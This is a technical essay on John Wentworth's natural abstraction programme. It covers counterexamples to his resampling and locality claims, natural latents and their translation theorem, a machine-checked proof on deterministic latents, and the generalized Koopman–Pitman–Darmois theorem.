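Suppose we resample one variable at a time, starting from A = 00, S = 0, B = 11. At S = 0 the two bits of A must match, so neither can change on its own. The same is true of B. S can't change either, because S = 1 would require B to be 00 and S = 2 would require A to be 11. The process therefore never leaves this state. It also can't enter this state from another state, because a single resampling that led in could also lead out.

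The other eleven states are all connected. At S = 1 the bits of A can change freely, and at S = 2 the bits of B can. When A = 11 and B = 00, S can take any of its three values, which connects the states at S = 1 to those at S = 2. The two remaining states at S = 0 connect to these as well, because S can change to 1 when both pairs are 00 and to 2 when both are 11.

So resampling conserves exactly one fact, which is whether the system started in the isolated state. Suppose it didn't, and suppose that S = 0. Three states remain, and they are equally likely:

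- A = 00, B = 00
- A = 11, B = 00
- A = 11, B = 11

If A is 00, B must be 00. If A is 11, B can be 00 or 11. A and B each have 0.918 bits of entropy, and together they have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so they share 2 × 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.25 bits of information. In the original distribution, they shared none once S was known. Conditioning on the conserved fact creates a dependence between A and B that the graph doesn't allow, so the locality claim is false.

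The three facts in Wentworth's sketch all hold here. Each bit of A still depends only on the other bit and S, and the same goes for B. The sketch fails only in the step from single variables to the whole graph.

The dependence arises because the conserved fact is about A and B jointly. Two dice are independent, but they become dependent given that they did not both land on six, because if one shows a six, the other doesn't. Similarly, given that the system is not in the isolated state, A = 00 and B = 11 can't occur together at S = 0.

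Resampling two variables at once removes this counterexample. Redrawing both bits of A together lets the isolated state change to A = 11, S = 0, B = 11, so all twelve states are connected. Nothing is then conserved, and A and B are again independent given S.

But the same construction works against any fixed number of simultaneous resamplings. For example, if A and B are triples of bits, with 000 and 111 in place of 00 and 11, changing two variables at a time is not enough to leave the isolated state. The three other states at S = 0 remain equally likely, and A and B again share 0.25 bits.

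### When locality survives

A corrected version of the claim holds for any region of the graph if the conserved information can be computed from the variables outside that region. Call the outside variables with links into the region its boundary. In the original distribution, once the boundary is known, the variables further away give no more information about the region. The conserved information is a function of the boundary and those further variables, so it adds nothing either. The region is therefore still independent of the variables beyond its boundary, given both the boundary and the conserved information.

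The counterexample violates this condition. If S = 0 and B = 11, one can't tell whether the system is in the isolated state without looking at A.

In an infinite system, the condition holds for every finite region if we count information as conserved only when it survives resampling any finite number of variables at once. Such information must be computable from the variables outside any finite region, since otherwise resampling that whole region could change it. This supports Wentworth's picture of the gear, at least as an idealization. We can measure the gear's rotation without looking at a particular chunk, so knowing the rotation creates no new connections between that chunk and distant ones.

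Wentworth also claimed that locality survives in Bayes nets, whose links are arrows, but this claim fails even for highly redundant information. He left out the proof because he expected it to involve nothing new.

Suppose someone rolls two dice and announces whether the total is at least seven, and a thousand people write the announcement down. The Bayes net has an arrow from each die to the announcement and none between the dice, because the rolls are independent. Resampling one variable at a time conserves the announcement. But if the total is at least seven and one die shows a one, the other must show a six. The dice are therefore not independent given the conserved information, so the distribution doesn't fit the original net.

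Adding more copies of the announcement doesn't help. Even with infinitely many, the announcement would be preserved after resampling any finite number of variables, and the dice would still depend on each other. The version without arrows avoids the problem only because its graph must already link the two dice, which both appear in the term that determines the announcement.

This matters because Wentworth planned to use the result. In the 2022 post, he wrote that the locality results and gKPD together would let a program calculate abstractions in time roughly proportional to the cube of the system's size. His later argument that abstractions have an exponential form also relied on the Bayes-net version.

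### Telephone limits as conserved information

The telephone claim was the main result of the 2022 post, because it would replace the separate summaries for different blankets with a single one. Let F(X) contain everything that resampling conserves, and let B₁, B₂, … be any infinite sequence of nested Markov blankets that don't overlap. He claimed that

I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

For the gear, the blankets could be successive layers of metal around a chosen chunk. If resampling conserves only the overall rotation, someone who knows the rotation learns almost nothing about the innermost layer by examining a very distant one.

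Wentworth's proof begins with the locality claim, which he needs to treat the blankets as a Markov chain given X⁰. He then repeats the telephone argument to conclude that a deterministic constraint, fₙ(Bₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Bₙ₊₁), must carry whatever information survives. Resampling conserves the value of this constraint, because while one blanket changes, the other still holds the value. X⁰ therefore already determines the value, so learning it adds no information once X⁰ is known.

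This proof fails at the start because the locality claim is false. It also assumes exact constraints between neighbouring blankets, but the example of the copied strings showed that information can travel indefinitely without them.

*Natural Abstractions* sketches a different argument that avoids both problems. It aims to show that f∞, the limit of the posterior summaries fₙ(Bₙ) along a sequence of blankets, is a function of the conserved information. Suppose we resample one variable in the seventh blanket. No variable belongs to two blankets, so all later blankets stay the same, and so do their summaries and the limit f∞. If the variable belongs to no blanket, nothing in the sequence changes.

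We can repeat this any finite number of times. After a thousand resamplings, at most a thousand blankets have changed, and infinitely many later ones have not. So, for every finite t,

f∞(Xᵗ) = f∞(X⁰) with probability 1.

The argument doesn't require the graph to stay local or neighbouring summaries ever to agree exactly. In the string example, layer 10 contains 1,024 strings. Redrawing one of them changes the average length in that layer but not in later layers, so the limiting average doesn't change.

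It matters that the blankets don't overlap. Suppose the same notebook belongs to every blanket. Its contents are then available at any distance, but if there is no other copy, resampling the notebook once erases them.

The same idea proves Wentworth's original formula, provided that F(X) means everything that no single resampling can change and that B₁ has finite entropy. Resampling a variable doesn't change F(X), by definition, and it doesn't change any blanket beyond the one that contains the variable. So if we can calculate a quantity from F(X) and the blankets beyond the nth, however large n is, no single resampling can change that quantity, and F(X) already includes it. The infinitely distant blankets therefore add no information to F(X), and it follows from the reverse-martingale theorem that I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) tends to zero. This is essentially the result that Soares and Wentworth discussed,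 with whole blankets in place of single variables.

### Why the infinite-time version is harder

Wentworth defined redundant information through X^∞, the state after infinitely many resamplings. After any finite number of steps, all but finitely many variables still have their original values. But after infinitely many steps, the process may have redrawn every variable infinitely often and left no blanket unchanged, so an argument that relies on unchanged blankets doesn't automatically extend to X^∞.

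Proving the claim for infinite time requires defining X^∞ and then showing that the long-run distribution P(X^∞ | X⁰) retains every quantity that survives each finite number of steps. Chan, Lang and Jenner listed both among the tasks for future work and considered their own sketch too informal to establish that the claim is provable.

Both are possible for the version of the process that picks variables with unequal probabilities, because its forecasts of bounded functions converge to the functions' expected values given the conserved information. The entries of f∞ are probabilities, so they are bounded, and the finite argument shows they are conserved. Their long-run forecast is therefore their current value, so P(X^∞ | X⁰) alone is enough to calculate f∞.

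The question remains open for the setting Wentworth had in mind, where a large finite system and the number of steps both grow. A finite system has only finitely many blankets, so f∞ is defined only for an infinite system. A theorem would also have to specify how fast the system and the number of steps grow, because the answer depends on those rates, as it did for the measured stick.

Even where the telephone claim holds, the two definitions of abstraction are not equivalent. The argument shows only that redundant information contains the telephone limits, though Wentworth presented the agreement of the two definitions as strong evidence that he was on the right track. Redundant information can contain much more. For example, in an infinite row of independent coin tosses, each with one exact written record, resampling single variables conserves every toss, although no information passes from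 one toss to the next. If the blankets are successive coins with their records, every telephone limit is empty, but the redundant information is infinite. Resampling two variables at once removes this difference.

*Natural Abstractions* gives a similar informal argument that redundant information also contains minimal latents, the smallest hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent.

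### Should early results be formal?

Chan, Lang and Jenner cited the mistaken locality proof as an example of why Wentworth should state and prove results more precisely. They accepted that intuition and examples are a good way to introduce an idea, but wanted exact statements to follow. A formal proof makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't rule them out. A formal statement is also easier to criticize because one counterexample refutes it, whereas a critic of an ambiguous claim has to refute every reading.

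They also thought precision would help readers separate theorems from the interpretations around them. A careful reader can do this with an informal post, but someone reading quickly can easily get the wrong impression, and they considered the telephone theorem an example.

Wentworth could reply that other people can do the formal work. The critics agreed that such a division of labour can succeed, and gave the invention of the transistor as an example. But somebody has to do the formal work, and the telephone theorem and gKPD had been public for about a year and a half before the three critics published the first full formalizations.

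Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only when they know the right formality. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work defensible, often by adding assumptions that permit a complete proof but don't match reality. He was trying to find the right pieces quickly, and planned to leave a defensible proof until he had them all. He saw little value in helping others find mistakes in places where he already expected the formal setting to change. He granted part of the criticism, and said that it is hard to be precise and readable at the same time.

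One of the critics largely sympathized, admitting to having included material in past papers only to make them defensible and agreeing that there is little point in formalizing the wrong setting. But the critic thought one can be precise without being drawn to the wrong questions, and saw an opposite danger in thinking constantly about important problems without ever producing a result anyone can use. The critic also guessed that Wentworth's style of argument would work for very few people in the long run.

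Wentworth warned in the 2022 post that his proofs probably contained subtle errors, which he expected a mathematician could patch. He was roughly right about the telephone claim, since its conclusion can still be proved for an infinite system in a different way. He was too optimistic about the locality claim. Its Bayes-net version fails in an example with two dice and an announcement, and anyone who had tried to write out the proof he skipped would have had a good chance of noticing the error.

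### A formal proof that failed

A later resampling theorem came with a full written proof. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published in August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell considered two variables, X₁ and X₂, that carry nearly the same information about a third variable, Λ, in the sense that once either is known, the other adds at most ε about Λ. They replaced Λ with a new variable, Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. By construction, X₁ adds nothing about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The theorem was that X₂ adds at most 9ε about Λ′ once X₁ is known.

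Unlike the 2022 results, this one applied to finite systems and had an explicit error bound. The proof had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with an uninformative constant most of the time. This reduces all the errors in the same proportion, so it seems enough to prove the theorem for extremely small errors.
2. For small errors, approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
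3. Connect the two distributions of interest by three short distances, each at most √(ε/2). The total is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to understand the proof and improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, and they spent several more days confirming it. The approximation in the second step is accurate only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome. The first step makes the probabilities smaller but leaves their ratios unchanged. If one distribution makes an outcome a thousand times as likely as the other does, the approximation understates that outcome's contribution to the divergence by a factor of about three, however small the total error becomes.

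They also posted counterexamples to the theorem itself in the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the first, the new error was more than ten times the larger of the original two. In a later one, the ratio grows without limit, so no constant could replace the 9.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches but had put them down to rounding errors. One of the two challengers had made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. Software that calculates to arbitrary precision ruled out rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell then put the probability at over 80% that the counterexample exposed "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

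The episode supports the critics' point that exact statements are easier to refute. Two outsiders could check each step, locate the faulty one and test the stated bound on a computer. But formality had not prevented the mistake, and the chosen divergence turned out to be the wrong measure of error for this theorem. Wentworth's worry about adopting a formal setting too early applies to that choice.

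On 31 October 2025, Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a replacement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. This makes it possible to add up short distances directly, without the faulty approximation. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the original errors under this measure, and one draws the new variable using X₁, the error that resampling leaves is at most

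(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

When the two original errors are equal, this is again nine times their common value. A reader suggested that the older measure had failed because it averages errors over the original distribution. A badly predicted combination may be too rare there to matter, but resampling can make it common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes large disagreements in both directions.

Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout the theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a clear interpretation as the expected extra log loss from predicting with the wrong distribution, and Lorell wanted a better reason to replace it than a working proof.

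## Latent variables that make the parts independent

Resampling picks out the local fashion in Soares's town only if there are infinitely many windows, although a handful is enough to reveal it. In December 2022 Wentworth began instead to define abstractions by how they explain a system. The fashion is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved variable used in a model to explain the observations. For someone who knows the fashion, the windows are independent. This property, called mediation, is defined for two windows as well as for infinitely many.

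### The smallest mediator

Mediation alone doesn't pick out a useful concept. A complete list of facts about every tree makes the trees independent, because it leaves nothing to learn, but such a list is not the concept of a tree. Wentworth therefore defined a minimal latent as the mediator that contains the least information about the parts. Let X stand for all the parts together. A mediator Λ is minimal if every other mediator Λ′ satisfies

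I(Λ; X | Λ′) = 0,

so that someone who knows Λ′ can learn nothing more about the system from Λ.

Wentworth argues that a minimal latent contains only redundant information. With two parts, X₁ is a mediator, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. A minimal latent can't contain more information about the system than either of them, so all of its information must be available from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. With more parts, any set that leaves out one variable is a mediator. The information in a minimal latent is therefore still available when any one variable is missing, and resampling one variable at a time conserves it.

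This argument assumes that a minimal latent exists, and often none does. For example, the fair coin and the written record that is wrong 10% of the time have no perfectly redundant information, so a minimal latent would have to be as uninformative as a constant. But a constant doesn't mediate between them, because they share 0.53 bits of information. The coin and the record are both mediators, and no mediator is smaller than both.

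Wentworth knew about this problem. He concluded that a minimal latent exists exactly when the parts are independent given their perfectly redundant information. His first remedy was to return to infinite systems and weaken mediation, so that any finite group of variables only had to be nearly independent of all but finitely many others, given the latent. Two oaks could then resemble each other more than the general concept of a tree explains. He used the telephone claim to argue that such a latent exists if each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. He expected one to exist without that restriction too, but had no proof or sketch of one.

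### Natural latents

Natural latents allow small errors in place of infinite limits. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell require two things of a latent Λ:

- Mediation: the parts are nearly independent given Λ. For two parts, this means I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med.
- Redundancy: each part nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

Both errors are in bits. With two parts, the redundancy condition means that either part alone is enough to recover Λ. With more parts, it is stricter than the condition in earlier posts, which required only that Λ be recoverable after the loss of any one part. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* discusses the change.

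The fashion now counts as a good natural latent in Soares's finite town. If the town's 100 windows are split into two groups of 50, the groups are independent given the fashion, so the mediation error is zero. Someone who sees only one group has about 2 × 10⁻¹² bits of uncertainty left about the fashion, which is the redundancy error. With ten windows in two groups of five, the redundancy error is 0.04 bits, which is still small enough for the fashion to be a good natural latent.

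The definition also works at finite distances. In the earlier chain with 100 fast bits, ten slow bits and one permanent bit, the eleven slow and permanent bits are a natural latent between the start and step 100, with a redundancy error of 0.015 bits and almost no mediation error. After a million steps, the redundancy error of the same latent is nearly 10 bits. Wentworth and Lorell call this timescale separation. Because one can ask which summary works over a given range, the definition partly answers the objection that a limit at infinite distance discards the gear's rotation speed.

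### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem of the 2025 paper is that a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ of the same system that satisfies redundancy.

In the exact case, redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Choose a value λ of the mediator and a value v of Λ′, and let p be the probability that Λ′ = v given λ. Whenever Λ′ = v, both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal v. Given λ, each of these events has probability p, and they are independent, so the probability that both happen is p². Therefore

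p = p²,

and p is either 0 or 1. Given λ, every value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The approximate version is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove it by manipulating Bayes nets, but for two parts the ordinary rules of information are enough:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ)

≤ ε_red + I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ)

= ε_red + I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

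≤ ε_red + ε_med + ε_red.

The last step holds because X₂ leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so X₁ can't remove more than that.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it is a function of every mediator, and every redundant latent is a function of it. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. If a system has two natural latents, each determines the other. These results hold to within the stated errors.

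### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. This kind of indeterminacy, in which two theories can agree on every observation but have nothing in common internally, is well known from the work of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both are mediators, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

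Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could use this to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If temperature is a natural latent between two regions of a gas, any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the dependence between the regions must contain enough information to compute the temperature. The later theory may also contain much that the temperature doesn't determine. The guarantee assumes that the two theories' predictions agree exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines what can go wrong when they agree only approximately.

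### Two thousand coin flips

In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, with all biases between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent once it is known. For the redundant latent, Wentworth and Lorell take the majority result of the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

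The formula then implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so the redundancy error counts only once, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

The majority is highly redundant but a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share 2.9 bits given the majority. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) proposes the first binary digit of a coin's bias as a deterministic natural latent for two batches of 200 flips. That digit is also a poor mediator. If all biases are equally likely, the batches still share about 1.8 bits given the digit.

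A finer summary mediates better but is harder to recover. Suppose we divide the possible proportions of heads into equal ranges and let the latent be the range containing the first batch's proportion. The first batch determines this latent exactly, so the only redundancy error comes from guessing it from the second batch.

| Number of ranges | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
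| 1 (a constant) | 0 bits | 3.9 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 2 (the majority) | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 4 | 0.16 bits | 2.0 bits | 2.2 bits |
| 8 | 0.35 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 16 | 0.7 bits | 0.6 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1,001 (the exact count) | 6.1 bits | 0 bits | 6.1 bits |

Of the options in the table, sixteen ranges give the lowest total error. According to *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, either of two batches of 1,000 rolls approximately determines the bias of a die to reasonable precision. The table shows that the choice of precision matters, and that none of the listed choices makes both errors small for a coin. More flips don't reduce the lowest total error. With 100 times as many, one could use ranges a tenth as wide, but the lowest total would still be about 1.3 bits. It would be a smaller fraction of the information the batches have in common, which would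 rise to about 7.2 bits.

The choice of parts matters even more. If each flip is a separate part, any single part gives little information about the bias, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many observations into a few large groups.

### Random latents and deterministic ones

The redundancy condition above asks each part to determine the latent. An earlier version asks only that each part contain nearly all the information about the latent that the whole system does:

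I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

A latent that satisfies this version and mediation is called a stochastic natural latent, because its value can stay random even when every part is known. A reader commenting on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, which influences whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If the two signs nearly always agree, seeing the second adds little information about the temperature, but both together don't reveal it exactly.

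The exact bias of the coin has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.5 bits for each batch, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. If the 2,000 flips were split into ten batches of 200, a single missing batch would add only 0.08 bits. In this sense, any large part of the data is enough to estimate the bias.

Stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee of translation. Any stochastic natural latent still satisfies the conditions with an unrelated coin toss appended, but nothing in Bob's model determines the toss. A March 2025 version of the paper used stochastic latents, and Wentworth and Lorell later called an earlier write-up "mediocre", mainly because of the caveats that stochastic latents required.

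They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and in August they announced their own. It had three steps:

1. Resample the latent from one part, so that one redundancy condition holds exactly.
2. Improve the latent until none of its errors can fall without another rising.
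3. Merge any values of the latent that predict the same distribution for a part.

In the bathroom example, the result would be roughly a two-valued latent, with one value for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for temperatures at which it doesn't. But step 1 relied on the theorem that resampling approximately conserves redundancy. Harwood and Gillen refuted that theorem in October 2025, so the new proof failed too.

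### The corrected resampling results

Two corrected results about resampling followed. Lorell's replacement under the Jensen–Shannon divergence covers mediation as well as redundancy. If one resamples the latent from X₁, whose redundancy error was ε₁, the new mediation error is at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell also derives a simpler bound, in which each new error is at most five times the sum of the three original errors.

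The other result keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence but measures something slightly different. Suppose that a forecaster sees only X₂, uses it to guess X₁, and predicts Λ from that guess. The forecaster's prediction is

R(Λ | X₂) = Σ P(X₁ | X₂) · P(Λ | X₁), summed over the values of X₁.

The updates under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* include a proof that the average penalty for using R instead of the full P(Λ | X₁, X₂) is at most I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This average is over the original distribution, not the resampled one used in the failed theorem. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to a more general version for arbitrary Bayes nets.

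Neither result produces a deterministic latent, so Harwood and Gillen tried to prove the conjecture another way. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* (2025), pointed out that some deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁ | X₂); for a copy of X₂, the only error is H(X₂ | X₁). The smallest of these three numbers is therefore an upper bound on the best deterministic error. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that bound, the conjecture would follow.

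This plan can't work in general. A comment under the post by Harwood and Gillen, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), describes two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but all three of Harwood's numbers equal k bits.

Their numerical evidence still favoured the conjecture. For pairs of yes-or-no variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for two yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to take either value, but had no promising approach to the general case.

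### A machine-checked proof

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function of the two variables whose three errors, measured by the deterministic conditions, add up to at most C times the sum of Λ's stochastic errors. The constant C is the same for every such system.

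Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Later proofs lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and another showed that C can't be below 1.948, slightly more than the numerical searches had suggested. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, without AI, confirmed that the proof also settles that version. Another reader extended the result to any number of parts, with a bound that depends on how many parts there are.

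A factor of 96 is too large to be useful in the coin example. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee would improve on the constant latent only if the stochastic error were below about 0.04 bits. If C turned out to be close to 2, the bound would be about 2 bits, not far above the 1.3 bits in the table.

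The reader who extended the result also wanted a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, found that this version is false. In one example of its construction, the variables are the coin and its 90% accurate record, and the stochastic latent reveals the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant latent fails the stricter requirement because its mediation error is slightly higher, at 0.531 bits. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times that of the stochastic latent. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent is made to reveal the coin less often. But if the deterministic latent is allowed to mediate very slightly worse than the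 stochastic one, the constant meets the requirement and the counterexample no longer works.

The proof settles whether the conjecture is true but doesn't yet explain why. Lorell didn't write it out in prose and hoped that a simpler proof would be more enlightening. The reader who contributed the extension doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider research programme.

### Existence, parts and encoding

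Many systems have no good natural latent. According to Wentworth and Lorell, two variables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. For the coin and its 90% accurate record, the best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits, almost as much as the 0.53 bits they share. Lorell's theorem doesn't help here, because it gives a good deterministic latent only where a good stochastic one exists. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) poses the related question of whether every pair of variables has a largest approximately redundant latent when mediation isn't required.

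Natural latents also depend on how one divides the system into parts. For the two particles on a line, the shared sign is an exact natural latent if the parts are the two positions, but not if they are the centre of mass and the separation, because the separation carries no information about the sign. Translation is therefore guaranteed only if Alice and Bob agree on the parts as well as the predictions.

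The parts also have to be the right size. A single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant over atoms. Requiring only that the concept can still be inferred after removing any one atom is too lenient, because any fact that can be inferred from either of two atoms would pass. Larger chunks of tissue would work better, but someone has to choose how to divide the tissue.

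A latent can satisfy the conditions and still be large or hard to compute. For a million random bits and an exact copy of them, the natural latent is all million bits. The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but the function could be a table too large to store. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that two agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which latents the words refer to, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

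## Short summaries and the exponential form

Wentworth's generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem (gKPD) applies to systems with a short summary, although natural latents can be very large. If D numbers capture all the information that a large, sparsely connected system contains about some target, then most of the system must depend on the target in exponential-family form. The theorem assumes that the short summary exists, and it does not show that abstractions meet its premises.

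### The theorem of the 1930s

The classical theorem concerns repeated independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, states it for smooth densities that are never zero. There is a sufficient statistic with the same number of coordinates for every sample size if and only if the densities form an exponential family. Führer finds the result implicit in a 1934 paper by Fisher. Darmois published a version in 1935, about a year before Koopman and Pitman.

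One direction is easy, because the exponents of independent draws add, as they did for coin tosses:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = h(x₁) ⋯ h(xₙ) · exp(u(θ) · [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)]) / Z(θ)ⁿ.

The sum in square brackets is a sufficient statistic, and its length doesn't depend on n. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ², the features are x and x², and u is the pair (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)). The samples 2, 4, 9 and 1, 6, 8 each have a sum of 15 and a sum of squares of 101, so they lead to the same posterior for the mean and the variance.

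The hard direction of the theorem is that no family outside the exponential families has such a summary. For example, the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has density proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the centre. The samples 2, 4, 9 and 1, 6, 8 have the same total and the same total of squares, but the first is 1.36 times as likely under θ = 2 as under θ = 5, while the second is 3.7 times as likely under θ = 5 as under θ = 2. The two totals are therefore not enough. No other short summary is enough either, because the density of n readings is proportional to one over a polynomial in θ whose roots determine every reading. Someone who knows the whole posterior can reconstruct all the data except their order.

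### Conditions that the short version leaves out

Suppose the draws are uniform between 0 and θ. Draws of 2, 5 and 7 rule out every θ below 7, and for larger θ their joint density is 1/θ³. Draws of 1, 3 and 7 lead to the same conclusion. The largest draw is a one-number sufficient statistic for any known sample size, yet these distributions do not form an exponential family. The theorem does not apply here because the range of possible values changes with θ.

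This condition is easy to forget. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) omits it in giving the usual short version, that exponential families are exactly the distributions whose sufficient statistics don't grow with the data. The uniform distribution is a counterexample to that version. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out the same omission in Jeffreys's classic textbook, which discusses the uniform distribution one section earlier. Wentworth also left the condition out of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* until a reader raised the uniform example. His generalization needs the condition too, since a single number summarizes however many uniform draws there are, and none of them has the exponential form.

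Another reader asked what "dimension" meant in the theorem, since any data set can be summarized in one number by interleaving the digits of its values, if any function is allowed. Wentworth replied that the proof assumes differentiability.

Requiring the summary to be continuous would not be enough to force the exponential form. No continuous function can assign a different number to every point of a plane, but Izzo (2016), in *Existence of Continuous Functions That Are One-to-One Almost Everywhere*, showed that a continuous function can do so outside a set of measure zero. If the data have a density, they land in that set with probability zero, so such a function is a continuous one-number summary that loses no information. Limiting how steep the function can be rules this out. For distributions on the real line whose densities are positive almost everywhere, Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient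 Statistics and Exponential Families*, showed that the family must be exponential if a locally Lipschitz function (one with bounded steepness in any small region) reduces a sample of two or more draws to one sufficient number.

Requiring a summary to be smooth does not prevent it from packing many discrete variables into one number. Thirty yes-or-no variables fit into a single whole number if the first counts 1, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, and this weighted sum is a smooth function. Wentworth's theorems therefore assume continuous variables, which excludes the coins and windows of the earlier examples.

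The target also needs enough possible values for the theorem to be informative. If θ can only be 0 or 1, the posterior is a single probability, and one number summarizes any amount of data from any pair of distributions, even Cauchy distributions. The exponential form is then automatic, with the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities as the feature. In general, m − 1 numbers are enough for a target with m possible values, so the theorem adds something only when D is smaller than m − 1.

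### Wentworth's three versions

The first version in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* keeps the variables independent given θ but lets their distributions differ. Wentworth's picture is a group of scientists who estimate the same physical constants from many different experiments. If a D-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, then

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(u(θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)) · Π P(xᵢ | θ₀) · Π′ P(xᵢ | θ).

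Here Σ and Π run over the ordinary variables, and Π′ runs over a set E of at most D exception variables, which can depend on θ in any way. The vectors u(θ) and gᵢ(xᵢ) have at most D entries, and θ₀ is an arbitrary fixed value of θ.

For instance, suppose a hundred thermometers measure one temperature θ, each with normal errors of known standard deviation σᵢ. Then u(θ) = θ and gᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ/σᵢ², so a thermometer with half the error gets four times the weight. The features gᵢ differ between thermometers, but they all multiply the same function of θ, without exception, and their sum is a one-number summary.

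The most general version covers a Bayes net. Given θ, each variable may now depend on its parents, and the features become gᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ). The exceptions are at most D variables, together with their Markov blankets and the children of the variables in those blankets.

A simple case is a chain in which each value is θ times the previous one plus normal noise with variance 1. The density of one step is proportional to exp(−(xₜ₊₁ − θxₜ)²/2), and the part of the exponent that involves θ is θ·xₜxₜ₊₁ − θ²·xₜ²/2. Given the starting value, the sums of xₜxₜ₊₁ and xₜ² are therefore together sufficient for θ, whether the chain has ten steps or a million. Again there are no exceptions, although every value depends on the one before.

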